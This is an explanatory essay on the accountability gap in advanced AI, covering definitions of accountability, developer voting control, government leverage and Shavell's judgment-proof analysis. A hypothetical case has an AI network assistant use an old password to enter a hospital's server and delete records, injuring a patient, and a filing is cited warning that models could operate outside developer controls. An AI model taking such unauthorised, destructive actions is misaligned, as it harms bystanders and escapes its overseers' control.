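# The accountability gap in advanced AI: who decides, who bears the cost of failure, and how developers and governments can be made to answer

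## What does it mean to hold an AI developer or a government accountable?

Advanced AI usually means general-purpose models, which a company trains on very large amounts of data, at great expense, and which thousands of other organisations then use to write software, answer questions or carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Governments make similarly important decisions about which models to buy, how to use them in offices and armed forces, and what rules, if any, to set for everyone else. When such a decision goes wrong, it hurts some of the company's customers or the government's voters, as well as people who had no dealings with either.

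The accountability gap is the difference between the harm an actor's decisions can cause and the consequences that others can make that actor bear. If a company could cause a billion dollars of harm, and nobody could cost it more than a hundred million in damages, fines or lost business, its gap would be wide. People disagree about whether real companies and governments are in that position, and they can't make progress without defining a few terms that are often used interchangeably.

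### Accountability as a relation

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) traces the earliest known form of political accountability to ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. The English word comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, recounts in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed in 1085. The word now mostly describes rulers answering to citizens rather than subjects answering to their king. Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" because people use it so freely.

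His remedy was a narrow definition, which he wrote for the institutions of the European Union. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that researchers who study algorithms have since adopted it widely. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is any person or body that can call the actor to account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or sometimes a journalist. The process has four steps.

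1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, and explains and justifies it.
2. The forum questions the actor, about the facts or about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum passes judgement, favourable or unfavourable.
4. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, an order to pay damages, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation.

Bovens describes three stages, with possible consequences at the end. Counting the consequences as a separate step makes it easier to see where an accountability arrangement fails.

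This definition excludes much of what is called accountability, because it requires someone to justify what they did to a body that can judge them for it. A company that publishes its safety tests is being transparent, which helps a forum do its work, but no particular body has to examine what it publishes. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, and a licence condition is a form of control because it directs conduct in advance.

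Scholars have disagreed about whether the fourth step belongs in the definition, and some would stop at reporting and debate. Bovens keeps it because he argues that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. The sanction doesn't have to be used, so a regulator that could fine a company but has never needed to is still a forum. The forum also doesn't have to impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister in charge.

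Actors are held accountable for what they have already done, but people who expect to be questioned later tend to behave differently now. When a harm would be too large for any later payment to repair, most of the value of accountability comes from this effect on behavior beforehand.

Here the actor is always a person or an organisation, so an apology from a chatbot does not change the accountability of the company that built it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same definition to AI systems and concludes that in too many cases nobody can question or sanction them. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adds that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their increasingly human manner encourages users to treat them as if they were.

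### A hospital that never bought the model

In a hypothetical case, a company trains and releases a model. A software firm builds the model into an assistant that manages computer networks, and sells the assistant to a chain of warehouses. A warehouse employee asks it to find out why deliveries to a nearby hospital keep failing. The assistant finds an old password, uses it to enter the hospital's server, and deletes several thousand records that it classifies as duplicates. The hospital postpones operations for three days, and a patient whose allergy record was deleted receives the wrong drug and suffers lasting injury.

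| Party | What it does | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides whether to release it | The AI company |
| Deployer | Builds the model into a product or service and puts it to work | The software firm |
| User | Gives the system its instructions | The warehouse chain and its employee |
| Bystander | Suffers harm without having bought, used or chosen the system | The hospital and its patients |
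| Regulator | Sets and enforces rules under powers that a law gives it | A data-protection or health authority |
| State | Makes the law and runs the courts, and may also build, buy or use AI | The government of the country concerned |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A developer that sells its own chatbot is also a deployer. A government that runs a model in its tax office is a deployer too, and it makes the law under which anyone would complain.

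Suppose the hospital and the patient sue the developer. If every step works, the court makes the company hand over its test results, and the records of what the assistant did that evening come out. Lawyers question the people who approved the release. The judge then decides whether the company took proper care and whether it has to pay. Even if the court clears the company after hearing all the evidence, the company has been held accountable, because it had to answer for what it did.

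The chain can fail before anybody asks a question. The hospital sees only that records are missing. It may not know that an AI system was involved in the loss, let alone whose system it was. The warehouse knows what its employee typed, the software firm has the logs if it kept any, and the developer has the test results. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a well-known precedent in medicine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents,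 found it hard to blame any single person.

Even when the facts are known, someone has to be able to question the company about them. The health authority may have power over hospitals but not over software, and the developer may be in another country. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* lists the ways organisations can respond to a challenge. They can comply, concede a partial change, deflect or refuse. Deflecting is easy here, because the developer can say that it does not control how customers use its model, the software firm can blame the model, and the warehouse can say that it only asked about deliveries. Makers of ordinary software were using such defences decades ago. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* records designers who blamed their clients for poor specifications and creators who said they had no control over users.

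A judge who has all the facts still needs a standard to judge them by. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models, holds that accountability exists only when five elements are present: an actor, a forum, a process, standards and implications. The judge needs to know, for example, what tests a careful developer would have run on a model that customers might allow to act freely on a network. Where no settled practice exists, the judge has little guidance, and different forums may reach different verdicts on the same events. A data-protection authority would ask about the records, a health inspector about the patient, and a parliamentary committee perhaps about the release itself.

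Finally, a company can be found at fault and still suffer little. The fine may be smaller than the profit, or the company may be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay what the court awards. Courts will not compensate some losses at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, it is largely settled in common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from English law, that a defendant owes nothing for economic loss alone, without damage to the claimant's property. The injured patient would have a recognised kind of claim, but the hospital might have none for the income it lost in three days of postponed operations, depending on whether the court treated deleted records as damaged property.

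A forum must also decide whom to pursue inside an organisation. It can treat the company as a single actor, as courts usually do, which spares them from having to find a culprit. It can summon the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers. It can hold every member answerable for what the organisation did, which Bovens finds hard to square with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each individual by what they did. Bovens thinks this last approach is the fairest, but it is also the hardest to apply when many people contributed to the outcome, because it depends on knowing exactly who did what.

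### Task, blame, liability and office

"Who was responsible?" can be four different questions about the hospital.

Asking who is responsible may mean asking whose job something is. An engineer whose job is to test models before release is responsible for testing them, whether or not anything goes wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role-responsibility.

Holding an AI developer or a government accountable may mean blaming it morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think people are to blame for an outcome only if their actions helped cause it, they could have foreseen what might follow, and they were free to act otherwise. Some philosophers argue that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody meets these conditions, which is called a responsibility gap. The accountability gap is different because it can exist even when everyone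 agrees on whom to blame.

Legal liability is a court-enforced duty to pay for harm. It can fall on people whom few would blame. In the leading English case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He did his honest best to reduce the danger but made it worse. The fire spread to a neighbour's cottages, and the court held him liable. Liability also differs from accountability, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has urged people to distinguish the two. Parties settle the vast majority of injury suits before trial, so a company can pay for the harm in full without ever explaining itself in public. A legislative committee, by contrast, can question a chief executive for a day without making the company pay anything.

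Political accountability applies to those who hold public power. Voters delegate authority to representatives, who delegate much of it to ministers, who delegate to officials. Officials must in turn explain their actions to ministers, ministers to representatives, and representatives to voters, who can remove a government from office. Nobody elected the head of an AI company, so political accountability applies to developers only indirectly, through the laws that elected representatives pass. It is also limited for governments. If a state's own AI system had wrecked the hospital's records, and the hospital were in another country, its patients could not vote that government out. Criminal courts offer little help against a state. When Bovens was writing in 2007, most European countries exempted their central government from criminal liability, and he named only Norway, Denmark and Ireland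 as exceptions.

### The vocabulary of loss

Economists call the hospital's loss an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not choose the activity that caused it. Moral hazard is the habit of taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver with full insurance and no excess to pay, for example, might drive less carefully. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. Someone who invested $1,000 in the developer can lose at most $1,000, even if the company causes a billion dollars of damage.

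Tort is the branch of law that covers suits for injury between private parties. One advantage for bystanders is that the claimant needs no contract with the defendant, because everyone has rights against certain kinds of harm from everyone else. What the claimant must prove depends on the liability rule. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The court measures that care by what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, which is why the farmer was liable despite his good intentions. Under this rule, the patient would have to show that the developer tested its product too little or released it too soon. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, so the patient would only have to show that the product caused the injury in a way the rule covers.

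A public fund could compensate the patient and the hospital faster than any lawsuit. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point in the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that tort law is a slow and expensive way to compensate victims, and that it compensates them only when the person who injured them was at fault and has money. He concluded that its purpose must be to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter others from creating dangers. A fund that covered the hospital's loss but required nothing of the developer would not reduce the accountability gap.

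### The claim and its rival

More accountability is not always better. Bovens warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies". He offers three tests of an accountability arrangement: whether it lets citizens and their representatives control those in power, whether it curbs the abuse of concentrated power, and whether it makes institutions learn from their mistakes. An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. He devised the tests for public bodies, but the second and third can be applied fairly easily to a private developer.

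The claim at issue is that a few decision-makers hold power over advanced AI, and that they can lose far less than they can cause others to lose. Either part can be true without the other. An airline captain has power over several hundred lives but would die with the passengers, so his own stake is as large as anyone's. Millions of motorists pollute the air and pay for little of the damage, so most of the harm falls on others even though no small group decides. The claim about AI requires both parts to be true, and "lose" has to cover everything a forum can take away: money, a licence, a job, public office or liberty.

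The opposing view is that existing law already holds AI developers and governments accountable. On this view, a company that releases a dangerous model faces the same courts, regulators and prosecutors as one that sells a dangerous car, and a government that misuses AI answers to judges, legislators and voters, as it would for misusing anything else.

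## Who decides how advanced AI is built and released?

The best-known frontier developers in late 2026 are five American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large models. For most of the five American companies, filings and press reports show fairly precisely who is in control.

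The chief executive and senior staff decide whether to train or release a model, and a board of directors supervises them. Shareholders don't vote on these decisions, but they elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive with more than half the shareholder votes can usually choose the directors who supervise them.

Founders often keep a majority of votes by holding shares that carry extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs to own only slightly more than one eleventh of the company. Such shares are common outside AI too. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

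Founders hold much of the voting power at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has 60.6% of the company's votes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk controls 85% of the vote through these shares, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Seven co-founders of Anthropic share 50.1% of its ordinary votes, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

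OpenAI has published no comparable figure. It submitted its registration statement confidentially in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). When the company reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

| Company | Who controls the vote | Share of votes | Basis |
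|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.6% | Rijo, November 2026 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, its founders | Slightly more than half between them | Alphabet's annual reports of recent years |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk | 85% | Semafor, from the filing of May 2026, before the shares were on sale |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No public figure | SmartAsset |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% on ordinary matters | Anthropic, November 2026 |

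### Anthropic's single share with half the votes

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. It has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, and 49.9% of ordinary votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
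| F | A company called Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of ordinary votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Ordinary matters are those that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The Class F share has 501 votes for every 499 that Class A holders have, however many Class A shares exist, so Anthropic can sell new shares without reducing the founders' share of the vote. Shares with ten votes each don't give that protection, because a founder who sells enough of them loses the majority.

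The seven founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore direct the Class F share, although Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Dario Amodei has less personal control than Musk or Zuckerberg because he needs the votes of at least three colleagues.

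The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the vote, roughly what Zuckerberg has at Meta.

According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the drafts, Anthropic's first confidential draft registration statement had no founder share. The company added one later, without an expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes back the share without payment after a further 450 days. Libnanews reports that other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

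Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who want quick returns might press a company to release a model early, but at Anthropic they couldn't force it to do so, or to be more careful. Shareholders can still ask questions and sell their shares, but they have lost their strongest sanction, the power to vote out directors.

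The trust picks most of the board, which limits the founders' control. But Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, in his newsletter thezvi, that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

### What the companies can decide alone

The leaders of these companies choose what to train, including how large a model to build and which abilities to aim for. They decide how their staff may use a model before its release. They set safety thresholds, meaning the test results that would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. They choose when to release a model and to whom, and they can pause any of this work. Some laws require them to publish or report parts of the process, but the company normally decides first.

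Decisions about internal use are the hardest of these for outsiders to see, because customers can't complain about a model that isn't on sale and regulators may not know it exists. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that misbehaving models could undermine that work or operate outside its controls.

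A company can also withdraw a model it has already released. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It restored access in early July after reworking their safeguards, as the Hindustan Times reported.

A company loses more by slowing down the development of new models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. He says the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The founders have the votes to stop training, but they believe stopping alone would ruin the business. That belief might be wrong or self-serving, but as long as they hold it, taking power away from investors doesn't free the company from competitive pressure.

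### What governments control

Governments decide who can buy the hardware. The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the terms several times. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. A government can delay a foreign developer by refusing a licence, without examining the developer's models.

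Governments are also large customers. The American government provides a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, according to Semafor. In February 2026 it used its buying power against Anthropic. The government wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

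Some authorities can take a product off the market. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. Governments can also influence releases less formally. When Anthropic restored its two models in July, it said it was now working more closely with the American government on tests before release.

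A government can also choose not to regulate. If a legislature sets no safety standard for frontier models, the companies' own thresholds apply, and courts have little else to judge the companies by. Legislators seldom have to justify not passing a law, so this may be the decision governments can most easily avoid answering for.

### Why so few companies can do this

Computing power is the largest cost. Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion of cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. It must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total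 computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. For comparison, the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

The others spend on a similar scale. Meta's capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, while SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI alone, more than twice as much as the year before. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it earns from 2026 to 2030. Few organisations can raise that much. Anthropic's share sale could raise about $117 billion after costs, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*, but investors offered that money to a company that already had a leading model, and a newcomer would have to raise money before it had one.

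Even a newcomer with enough money would still have to obtain chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest layers. Established developers have reserved capacity years ahead. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have designed their own chips, OpenAI has announced one, and Anthropic is working on one. This makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but in most cases no less dependent on TSMC.

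Relatively few people know how to train a very large model, and they tend to work for organizations that have the computers to do it. Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI in 2020. The company now has about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, so it can afford to pay them very well. Meta has argued that it needs a new class of non-voting shares partly to retain its best staff.

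These costs also give power to companies with few or no votes. Google and SpaceX rent Anthropic the computers it depends on while also competing with it. Google's Class N shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, but Anthropic would find it hard to ignore a supplier it owes $111 billion.

### Does concentration make accountability easier?

There is a good argument that having a few large developers makes accountability easier. Courts and regulators can identify the decision-makers and question them. A small team of inspectors could plausibly visit five companies, but not five thousand. Large companies can also pay damages. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it is much more likely to be able to pay a court judgment than a start-up with the same model and little money. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns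 about children's safety, an amount that would have bankrupted most software companies.

The same settlement also supports the opposite view. The Straits Times reported that shareholder activists had tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company had pushed back. Because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, they couldn't win without him. The payment came only after the conduct it was meant to settle.

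Large companies can also make it harder to sue them. Terms in SpaceX's filing could force shareholders to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and could limit where they can bring claims. These terms bind only shareholders, but they remove one way a company's conduct becomes public.

Developers also have an advantage in lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Five developers can agree on what they want from a bill and hire people to argue for it, while the millions who might suffer from a failure don't yet know who they are. The heads of these companies also have access to political leaders that few others have. On 29 September 2026, Amodei and Zuckerberg were with Trump at the White House when he briefed the press after a meeting about AI.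 Access doesn't prove that a company gets its way, and several AI leaders, including Amodei, have asked for stricter regulation. The Hindustan Times notes that critics suspect them of wanting rules that would hold back competitors who give their models away.

A legal fight at Meta gives some idea of how far a controlling shareholder can resist challenges from other investors. In October 2026 the board approved a plan to give every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, could then have sold shares worth billions without losing any votes. Ten lawsuits followed, and the lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers. According to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*, Meta agreed not to issue the shares before or during the trial, which is due to start on 19 April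 2027. That also delays a $60 billion share sale that would have helped pay for its AI investments.

So a court can delay even Zuckerberg. But the plaintiffs were large investors with lawyers, and they sued over a duty that directors owe to shareholders. The patient in the hospital case has no such relationship with the developer. Concentration seems to help people who already have a recognised legal claim, since they know whom to sue and can expect to collect. It does much less for people who need a legislature to create a claim, because lobbying works best on legislatures.

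A company's ability to resist the government can sometimes be good. Anthropic had the resources to challenge the Pentagon, and a district judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. A company with ten employees might have given in, and then no court would have examined what the government did.

### Would giving the models away help?

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for distributing AI broadly rather than letting a handful of companies or governments control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Anthropic has told investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. One proposed remedy is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers and change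 it.

Open weights would give many more people control over how a model is used. A hospital that ran its own copy could keep using it if the developer suspended access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Independent researchers could examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's description, which would give courts and parliaments better evidence when they question the developer.

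However, nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can switch the model off or add a safeguard for everyone at once. With open weights, it can only publish a corrected version and ask people to use it. Someone who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old copy and can often train away its safeguards. If the assistant that deleted the hospital's records had run on a modified open-weight model, the developer would have had no logs and could have blamed the modification.

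The developer would still have made the decision to publish, and a court could hold it accountable for that decision, but a judgment years later wouldn't remove any copies.

Open release also spreads only some of the control over AI. The same few companies would still decide which models to train and whether to publish the next one, because publishing weights doesn't make training cheaper. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware too, so many users would rent it from the same cloud companies.

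How much it matters that developers lose control of openly released models depends on the worst thing a single copy could do. If that is writing spam, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the loss of control. If a copy could break into hospital networks by itself, the inability to recall it is a serious objection. Developers could publish their weaker models and keep the most dangerous ones on their own servers, but someone has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and at present that is usually the developer.

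### Would state control help?

Governments could instead take over the frontier developers, or build the most capable models themselves. Anthropic lists nationalisation among the risks to its investors. Supporters can point out that voters can dismiss a government, but didn't choose Musk, Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders and can't dismiss them. A state developer also wouldn't need to please investors, so it might delay a release more readily, though it could still face pressure to race against other states.

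The main problem with a government developing advanced AI is that it would be supervising itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics argued that the two jobs conflicted. A ministry that had spent $100 billion on a model would have similar reasons not to find fault with it. If the model harmed someone, the state might also be immune from a lawsuit.

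The Pentagon dispute illustrates another drawback. Anthropic could refuse to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company, and the disagreement went to open court. An official at a state laboratory who objected would more likely have resigned or followed orders, perhaps without the public hearing about it. It is reasonable to reply that elected leaders, not company founders, should decide what the armed forces may use, but giving leaders that authority makes it more important that courts and legislators can find out what they decide.

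A government can own an industry and still have an independent body oversee it. The French state owns most of its nuclear industry, including the power company EDF, and an independent safety authority inspects it. In 2017 the authority made EDF, which was already mostly state-owned, shut down all four reactors at Tricastin until it had reinforced the embankment of a nearby canal. The authority could do this because it had its own legal powers and engineers who understood reactors. A government that took over an AI developer would need to set up a similar authority beforehand, and many of the people qualified to staff it would be working for the developer.

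## Why can those who decide escape the cost of a failure?

A judgment-proof company can't pay its victims all that a court awards them. It also has little reason to spend money guarding against losses larger than its assets, because a company with $1 billion can't lose more than that. The standard analysis of this problem is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

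### A company that can't lose enough

Shavell's model needs four quantities. The letters here differ slightly from his.

- x is what the company spends on precautions.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident when the company spends x. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.
- h is the harm if the accident happens.
- y is the company's assets, which are the most it can lose.

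Precautions cost money and so do accidents. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) · h

The second term is the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. A strictly liable company adds up its costs in the same way, except that it can't pay more than it has. It minimises

x + p(x) · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) means whichever of h and y is smaller.

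If y is at least as large as h, the two formulas are identical, and a selfish company takes as much care as society would want. If y is smaller, the company takes too little. Society gains from more spending on care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. The company counts only y, so it stops sooner, when the last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. Shavell proves that a strictly liable company with very few assets takes no care, and that above some threshold its care rises with its assets.

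Suppose a model could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a $3 billion precaution would cut the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, leaving society $2 billion better off after paying for it.

Now suppose the developer can lose only $130 billion, roughly what Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. The precaution cuts the developer's expected loss from $1.3 billion to $0.65 billion. The developer would be spending $3 billion to save $0.65 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution.

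However, Anthropic is worth far more than its cash. A private funding round valued it at about $965 billion, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*, and a disaster that destroyed the company would cost its shareholders all of that. With about $1,000 billion at stake, the precaution would save the developer $5 billion, so the developer would buy it.

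A larger harm reopens the gap between what a precaution saves society and what it saves the developer. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a more destructive virus. If the harm were $16 trillion, halving its probability would save society $80 billion but the developer still only $5 billion. The developer would still pay for the $3 billion precaution but not for one costing $6 billion, even though the latter would leave society $74 billion better off.

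| Most the developer can lose | Harm | Society's saving | Developer's saving | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | $0.65 billion | $0.65 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $16,000 billion | $80 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Market value is a generous measure of what a company can lose. The shares may lose only part of their value if the company survives. Shareholders' losses may deter carelessness, but they don't compensate anyone, because much of the value disappears. Victims would also have to share what is left with other creditors, such as Anthropic's cloud suppliers. The realistic figure for y is probably between $130 billion and $1,000 billion. In the first example, the developer buys the precaution only if it stands to lose more than $600 billion.

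Shavell concludes that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The precaution would then remove the developer's whole expected liability instead of half of it, so any developer with more than $300 billion to lose would take it. But Shavell assumes that the court knows the right level of care. If a judge isn't sure whether a careful developer would have spent the $3 billion, the company can't be sure that spending it will free it from liability.

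Shavell also asks whether a company should take up a dangerous activity at all. He imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The plant looks profitable to the utility because other people carry most of the risk. In the AI example, releasing the model without the precaution creates $10 billion of expected harm, but a developer with $130 billion expects to pay only $1.3 billion of it, so it would release the model for a profit of $2 billion.

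Developers don't collect all the benefits of their models either. If a model helps to cure a disease, patients may gain far more than anyone paid for it, so a company that looks only at its own revenue might build too little. That's a fair argument against assuming that there is too much AI development. But it doesn't justify doing less safety work, because a more carefully tested version of the same model would bring most of the same benefits, perhaps a few months later.

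Insurance could restore some of the missing incentive, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, and seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that the victim would otherwise have borne. Insurers also can't cover a single accident that causes anywhere near a trillion dollars in losses.

### What Anthropic told its investors

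Anthropic has warned investors of something worse than a trillion-dollar accident. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company's registration statement said advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that the danger would be greater if people misused such systems, weaponized them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. Risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing.

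Companies list almost every conceivable danger in their IPO filings, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them. Anthropic's warning of a catastrophe doesn't mean it thinks one is likely, but it would make it hard for the company to argue after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen one. Anthropic seems aware of this, because it also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti (2026) quotes that line in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* and objects that the company counted harms only as possible costs to itself. He proposes a separate public risk statement about the harm its products could do to everyone else.

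He is right about the omission, but a prospectus is meant to tell investors what they could lose. In Shavell's terms, investors need to know about y, while everyone else needs to know about h. Even investors can't do much with a warning of extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in thezvi that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A trader who thinks extinction is more likely than the market does can't profit from being right, so the share price probably contains little information about that risk.

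### Rivals, missing defendants and early gains

Competition can make a precaution cost a developer more than it costs society. If the $3 billion precaution delays a release by a month, and rivals earn $4 billion that the developer would have earned, the precaution costs the developer $7 billion. It costs society only $3 billion, because the other $4 billion moves from the developer to its rivals. Even a developer with $1,000 billion to lose would save only $5 billion by taking the precaution, so it would decline to take it.

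Friedman calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers might prefer to be careful but none can trust the others to do the same. Anthropic's refusal to slow down on its own fits his description, although its suspension of two models in June suggests that competition still allows some costly precautions.

Sometimes victims have nobody to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who can't pay from "disappearing" defendants, whom nobody identifies. Both have too little reason to take care. If victims can trace only one accident in ten to the developer that caused it, even a developer rich enough to pay in full will expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm. In the example, taking care would then save it $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

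A court could make up for untraced accidents by multiplying the damages in the cases that victims win. That doesn't work against a company that can't pay, so that problem needs a different remedy.

AI seems quite likely to cause harm that can't be traced, as in the hospital case, especially if an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer. If a system costs ten million people $20 each, few will hire a lawyer. A class action, which covers many claimants in one suit, can sometimes help. In the worst catastrophes, there might be no claimants or courts left.

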